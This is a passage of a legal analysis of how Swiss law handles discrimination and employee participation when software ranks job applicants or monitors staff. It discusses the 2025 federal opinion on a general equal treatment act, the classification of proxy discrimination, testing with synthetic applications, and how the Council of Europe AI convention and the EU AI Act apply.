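Kasper's 2021 thesis started from the weakness that data protection law relies largely on individuals, who can refuse consent beforehand or sue afterwards. He considered individual lawsuits unrealistic now that employers collect data everywhere and link their systems, and proposed making enforcement more professional and more democratic instead. Wildhaber and Ebert agree with his diagnosis but point out that his proposals would require another complete revision of the Data Protection Act and its basic concepts, which they consider politically almost impossible so soon after the last one. This is one reason they turn to participation.

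### What say employees have over algorithmic systems

Swiss employees have participation rights mainly under the Participation Act and the Labour Act. If a firm has no elected representatives, its employees can exercise these rights themselves. The table is based on AlgorithmWatch CH's summary of the opinion, and its description of the right to consultation comes from Art. 48 of the Labour Act.

| Right | Where it applies | What it allows |
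|---|---|---|
| Information | Matters that employees or their representatives must know about to do their tasks | Learning about the employer's plans |
| Consultation | In particular, all questions of health and safety | Being heard before the employer decides, and receiving reasons if it overrides objections |
| Co-decision | A few topics, such as Sunday work | Approving or vetoing a measure |

For software, the second row matters most. Employees have no veto over an algorithmic system unless a collective agreement or the firm's own rules give them one, and they have a right to consultation only if the system affects health. Wildhaber and Ebert think that any system suitable for monitoring staff should count as affecting health, and that perhaps practically every algorithmic system should. They admit that the law is unclear on this.

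The link to health is clearest in monitoring. In the case studies, a delivery worker said managers asked what he had been doing for eight minutes when the next house was only 30 metres away. Some systems did not account for snow and ice, and employers sometimes disciplined drivers based on such measurements. An ordinance prohibits systems meant to monitor employees' behaviour, but in 2009 the Federal Supreme Court limited the ban to those that can harm health or well-being.

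An employer would have to consult its staff about a model that ranks outside applicants only on the widest reading of "health", because the model monitors nobody at work. A model that ranks employees for promotion is more likely to require consultation, since it evaluates their conduct and performance and may put them under pressure.

Participation has a clear advantage over data protection because an individual's consent cannot replace the collective right. An employer therefore cannot avoid consultation by having every employee sign a consent form. Representatives can also object on behalf of colleagues who would fear for their jobs if they complained, and can ask about a system before the employer introduces it, when it is easiest to change.

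In practice, employers seldom use the formal route. Some of the firms in the case studies only put information on the intranet, and many employees there did not know what the systems measured or which decisions followed. Others ran pilot projects in which selected employees, called "power users", collected praise and complaints from their colleagues. Wildhaber and Ebert accept that such informal channels may encourage honest feedback, but often nobody could tell whether it influenced the final system. Collective consultation was very rare. It might have been in the employers' interest, too, because employees who did not accept a system tended to trick it, which made the data less reliable.

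Employers who break the rules also usually face no sanction, and it is unclear when employee representatives can sue. Employers can dismiss representatives for economic reasons, which may discourage them from pressing an objection. The labour inspectorates, which supervise working conditions, step in only once a system has harmed someone's health.

Wildhaber and Ebert therefore recommend that legislators strengthen the right of representatives and trade unions to collective information about algorithmic systems, give employees more say, including continuing opportunities to object, and improve supervision. Employers and unions could also write such rules into collective agreements without waiting for parliament. AlgorithmWatch CH (2023) used the opinion for a position paper that also calls for stronger participation at several levels.

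A rejected applicant would benefit from this only indirectly. She doesn't belong to the workforce, so she can neither demand information under the Participation Act nor vote for the representatives who can. Well-informed representatives might ask which inputs a hiring model uses and whether it treats men and women differently, and so prevent some cases of discrimination before anyone applies. But they may not use their limited influence for people who don't work there yet. Employees who hope for promotion have more to gain, since the representatives answer to them and the model uses their data.

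## The 2025 federal legal opinion and the dispute over a general equal treatment act

The 2019 article predicted little benefit from a revised anti-discrimination law. Braun Binder and colleagues are more hopeful in their November 2025 legal opinion for the federal commissions on women's issues and against racism. They conclude that a general equal treatment act would give the most comprehensive protection. It would ban discrimination on many grounds by both the state and private parties.

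They found that Swiss law deals poorly with private discrimination of every kind, with or without software, and therefore want new rules to be technology-neutral. A rule for algorithms alone would not protect applicants from a prejudiced human recruiter.

### Are proxies direct or indirect discrimination?

The opinion's main doctrinal step is to treat discrimination through proxies as direct discrimination. Braun Binder and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect discrimination by causation. In their view, the protected characteristic is the reason for the disadvantage only in direct discrimination, and it remains the reason when a proxy stands in for it. They think the word "indirect" misleads people because a proxy works indirectly in the everyday sense.

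They acknowledge that writers elsewhere often classify proxies as indirect discrimination, and attribute this to the term's broader meaning in other legal systems. But the invented case shows that the other view also has substantive support. Men and women without a career break had the same chance of an interview, so it is hard to say that the women lost out because they were women. Treating the case as indirect discrimination also lets the employer explain why the criterion is necessary.

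The opinion's view is most convincing where a model has inferred applicants' sex from many small clues and recommends only men. It is less convincing for a single input that may have some bearing on the job. Braun Binder and colleagues don't say how closely an input must track a characteristic to count as a proxy for it. They also write that in these cases only the proxies, not the characteristic itself, have a direct causal link to the disadvantage, which is hard to reconcile with their premise. The classification is new even for two of the four co-authors, Thouvenin and Volz. *Diskriminierung* (2024), their short paper on possible legislation, still described proxies as a separate problem without assigning them to either category.

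Whether discrimination is labelled direct or indirect matters more than the opinion suggests. According to the opinion, the label may affect what a claimant has to prove but does not change the result, because both forms are unlawful. But the label also affects how easily an employer can justify its criterion. And since Braun Binder and colleagues themselves doubt that the protection of personality covers indirect discrimination, an applicant of foreign origin might have a claim under only one label. An anti-racism organisation suing on behalf of such applicants would have the same problem. This is probably the best practical argument for the opinion's view, which would let courts deal with proxies without waiting for parliament.

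### Proof from results and synthetic applications

Braun Binder and colleagues would judge a model by its results, provided there are enough of them, because outsiders can rarely see which inputs it relies on. If the employer in the invented case had drawn its 60 invitations by lot, a gap of 20 or more between men and women would occur only about once in 300 draws. With ten applicants of each sex and six invitations, the same invitation rates would give four men and two women. A gap at least that large would occur in more than 60% of random draws, so it would not show that the model discriminates. Small employers will seldom have enough real cases for this kind of test.

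Synthetic applications avoid this problem because the tester can make up as many as necessary, run them through the system and compare the results. But changing only the names can miss discrimination. Suppose the supplier of the invented model writes 1,000 applications from men and copies each one with a woman's name. Every pair gets identical scores and the model passes, although it halves real women's chances. To find the gap, the tester has to give the fictitious applicants realistic careers, with a break in 60% of the women's files and 20% of the men's. Changing only the career break would then show that it causes the gap.

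A rejected applicant cannot run these tests herself, because the employer or the supplier controls the system. The tests are mainly useful to firms that want to check their own software, organisations that can send fictitious applications, and courts that appoint an expert.

Firms can also test with real applicants' data. Braun Binder and colleagues see less conflict with data protection law in this than others do. The Data Protection Act does not forbid processing sensitive data, and they think a private firm looking for discrimination could nearly always rely on an overriding interest. Federal authorities, by contrast, need a statutory basis.

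### Access to the logic of largely automated decisions

At present, the special rights concerning automated individual decisions do not apply if a recruiter makes the final choice. Braun Binder and colleagues would extend one of them, the right to learn the logic behind a decision, to decisions that software largely determines. An applicant could exercise this right at any time without giving reasons, even if a recruiter had looked through the software's ranking and confirmed it.

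They are more doubtful about making private firms tell applicants about such software without being asked. Before extending this duty, they would want to know whether people notice the information and find it useful, and whether the benefit justifies making firms examine all their processes. They support both changes for public authorities, because people have a constitutional right to be heard by the state. They would not extend the right to human review, arguing that a human already takes part in the decision. That is a weak reason if recruiters mostly follow the software, as staff did in the St. Gallen case studies.

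The two commissions published their own recommendations, which mostly follow those of Braun Binder and colleagues but go further on this point. They want to extend both the right of access and the duty to inform, with different rules for public and private bodies. This would help applicants more, because an applicant who doesn't know that software ranked her has little reason to ask how it works.

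Either version would address Wildhaber and Ebert's complaint that most workplace systems fall outside the current rules. But an applicant would still not receive data about the other candidates, and firms can restrict access to protect trade secrets, as Thouvenin and Volz point out.

### What a general equal treatment act would change

The proposed act would ban direct and indirect discrimination and could build on the Gender Equality Act and parts of the disability statute. Germany and Austria already have such laws. Claimants would have a lighter burden of proof against both authorities and firms. Proceedings would be free except in cases of abuse, and specialised organisations could sue. The opinion suggests following the disability statute on which organisations may do so, which limits this right to those of national importance that have existed for at least ten years.

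The commissions call the act indispensable. They adopt the eased burden of proof, free proceedings and lawsuits by organisations. They also want the act to take account of people who suffer discrimination because of several characteristics at once, but neither they nor the opinion explains how a court should do this.

A general equal treatment act would help an applicant of foreign origin a lot. If the employer invited 40 applicants of Swiss origin and 20 of foreign origin, she could rely on an explicit ban on indirect discrimination, and her case would no longer depend on how a court classifies years spent abroad. How much the eased burden of proof would help depends on the drafting, because the existing rule in the Gender Equality Act excludes hiring and a new act that copied it would too. She would also still need some figures to make her case plausible, so the act would work better combined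 with the right of access or with tests by organisations.

The sanctions are the weakest part of the proposal, and the 2019 article had already criticised those in existing law. Braun Binder and colleagues give priority to orders to stop or undo discrimination and to declarations that it occurred. They raise damages and compensation only as a possibility, and suggest that negligence could be enough for an order while money would require intent. Discrimination by software is usually unintended, so few applicants would receive any money. For orders, the model would be a step back, because people can already demand an end to an infringement under the protection of personality without proving fault. In 2024, Thouvenin and Volz still wanted the act to include claims for damages, compensation and surrender of profits.

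The act would also not protect groups that aren't defined by a protected characteristic, such as people with long commutes, so the article's pessimism remains justified for them. The pessimism seems exaggerated for origin and age, where the lack of an explicit ban is a large part of the problem.

If a comprehensive act lacked a majority, parliament could limit it to fields such as work and education, or pass separate statutes for particular characteristics, for example one against racial discrimination. The revision of the disability statute, which the Federal Council sent to parliament in December 2024, is an example of the second approach. It would protect disabled people against discrimination by private employers and require these employers to make reasonable adjustments. An applicant with a reading disability could then ask for more time in an online test, but the bill would not protect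 applicants from discrimination based on foreign origin.

### A ban on discrimination in data protection law

The opinion's third proposal is to add a principle to the Data Protection Act that nobody may suffer discrimination through the processing of their personal data. The principle would be easy to draft. The federal data protection commissioner could investigate breaches on his own initiative or after a complaint, which would partly answer Kasper's objection that data protection relies too much on individuals. The commissions support the principle and add that any breach of it would count as an infringement of personality, which would make it easier for courts to treat discrimination as such an infringement.

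Braun Binder and colleagues, however, have serious doubts about using the Data Protection Act to ban discrimination. The Act exists to protect privacy and give people some control over their data, and a ban on discrimination would stretch it beyond that purpose. The commissioner's office is already very busy and has no special expertise in discrimination. Braun Binder and colleagues expect the principle to cover direct discrimination, so their classification of proxies would matter here too. A private employer could also try to justify a breach, for example by obtaining applicants' consent.

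This proposal is the closest of the three to the route Wildhaber and Ebert favoured, but it would not exclude data unrelated to work, whereas their strict reading of the rules on employee data would. None of the three gives employee representatives more say, which was Wildhaber and Ebert's main recommendation.

The commissions also make some more practical recommendations, such as a national advice centre for firms and victims, guidelines for developers, and possibly mandatory tests before a system goes on the market, including tests for discrimination. They ask for legal clarity about the data such tests need, although according to the opinion, the law is clear enough for private firms. Their stricter demands, such as a public register of systems and routine spot checks, mainly concern public authorities and would affect private employers much less.

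The commissions also urge the courts to treat discrimination by private parties as an infringement of personality under Art. 28 of the Civil Code. Braun Binder and colleagues see great potential in this approach and know of no scholar who expressly opposes it, but they doubt that the Federal Supreme Court would take a step that is properly a matter for parliament.

### The case for doing less

The main objection in principle to a general act is that it would restrict freedom of contract. Employers may normally choose their staff without having to defend the choice, and Braun Binder and colleagues concede that a general ban would interfere with this freedom quite strongly. Easing the burden of proof would increase the interference. A firm with uneven hiring figures but an innocent explanation might have to reveal in court how it selects people, and if it bought the software abroad, it might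 not be able to explain the model at all.

Braun Binder and colleagues consider the interference justified because the problem is serious. Their cautious approach to damages and their idea of listing typical reasons that justify unequal treatment are partly meant to limit the interference. Thouvenin and Volz also wanted a threshold to exclude trivial cases. The objection of principle is somewhat weaker because private employers have been subject to a ban on sex discrimination since 1996. The concern about cost is harder to dismiss, particularly for small firms.

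Another argument for restraint is that software is easier to correct than human behaviour, and Thouvenin and Volz think correcting it is also faster and cheaper. If so, heavy duties on software could backfire by driving employers back to recruiters whose prejudices nobody can test. This is a good reason not to burden algorithms more than people, and a technology-neutral act would avoid doing so. But it doesn't justify having no act, because a firm that faces no consequences has little incentive to test its software.

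The Federal Council's approach is more limited. Switzerland signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI on 27 March 2025. Its Art. 10 requires states to ensure that AI systems respect equality and the bans on discrimination in applicable international and domestic law. The convention applies mainly to public authorities and private parties acting for them, and leaves states wide discretion over other private uses. In February 2025 the Federal Council decided on a "minimal" implementation, with fewer duties for private parties than for the state. It wants to change only what is absolutely necessary, sector by sector where possible, with general rules only in central areas that affect fundamental rights. Braun Binder and colleagues conclude that the convention does not oblige Switzerland to extend its protection against discrimination.

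The business federation economiesuisse welcomed this approach, arguing that existing laws can already deal with many of the questions AI raises. It quotes the Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM), whose stocktaking, *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz*, supports the view that Switzerland's technology-neutral law is basically a stable foundation. That is a fair point where the law already bans a form of discrimination, whoever or whatever commits it, but it does not help an applicant of foreign origin if no clear ban applies. In a separate overview of the sectors, BAKOM also found that they face similar challenges, including discrimination, which is an argument for a general rule on discrimination.

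### The position in December 2026

Switzerland has not yet published a draft of the law to implement the convention. The Federal Council had asked for one by the end of 2026, and the Federal Office of Justice is responsible for it. On 28 October the Council took note of an interim report. The consultation on the binding rules is due in spring 2027, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung*. In a consultation, cantons, parties and associations comment on a draft before the government sends a bill to parliament.

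The government plans general rules for several areas, including non-discrimination. The draft may therefore address discrimination by software, but given the "minimal" approach, it seems unlikely to lead to a general equal treatment act. The government also published a guide to help associations and firms write voluntary AI codes. Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026) reports that 30 members of both chambers founded a parliamentary group on AI ahead of the consultation.

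Swiss firms that do business in the EU may have to do more. The EU's AI Act classifies software for selecting applicants as high-risk. Providers must manage its risks for as long as it is in use, whereas a Swiss impact assessment usually takes place only once, beforehand. They must also examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and may process sensitive data where strictly necessary to find and correct these biases. Employers must inform applicants even if the software only assists a human decision. The opinion expresses reservations about imposing this duty on Swiss firms. The Act covers a Swiss supplier that sells such a system in Germany and a Swiss employer that uses its results to fill a post there.

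The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of these duties for hiring systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. In its March comments on the proposal, Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat (2026), welcomed the Commission's aim of harmonising the EU's digital rules. Swiss firms can check the Act's current text to see whether the original date still applies.
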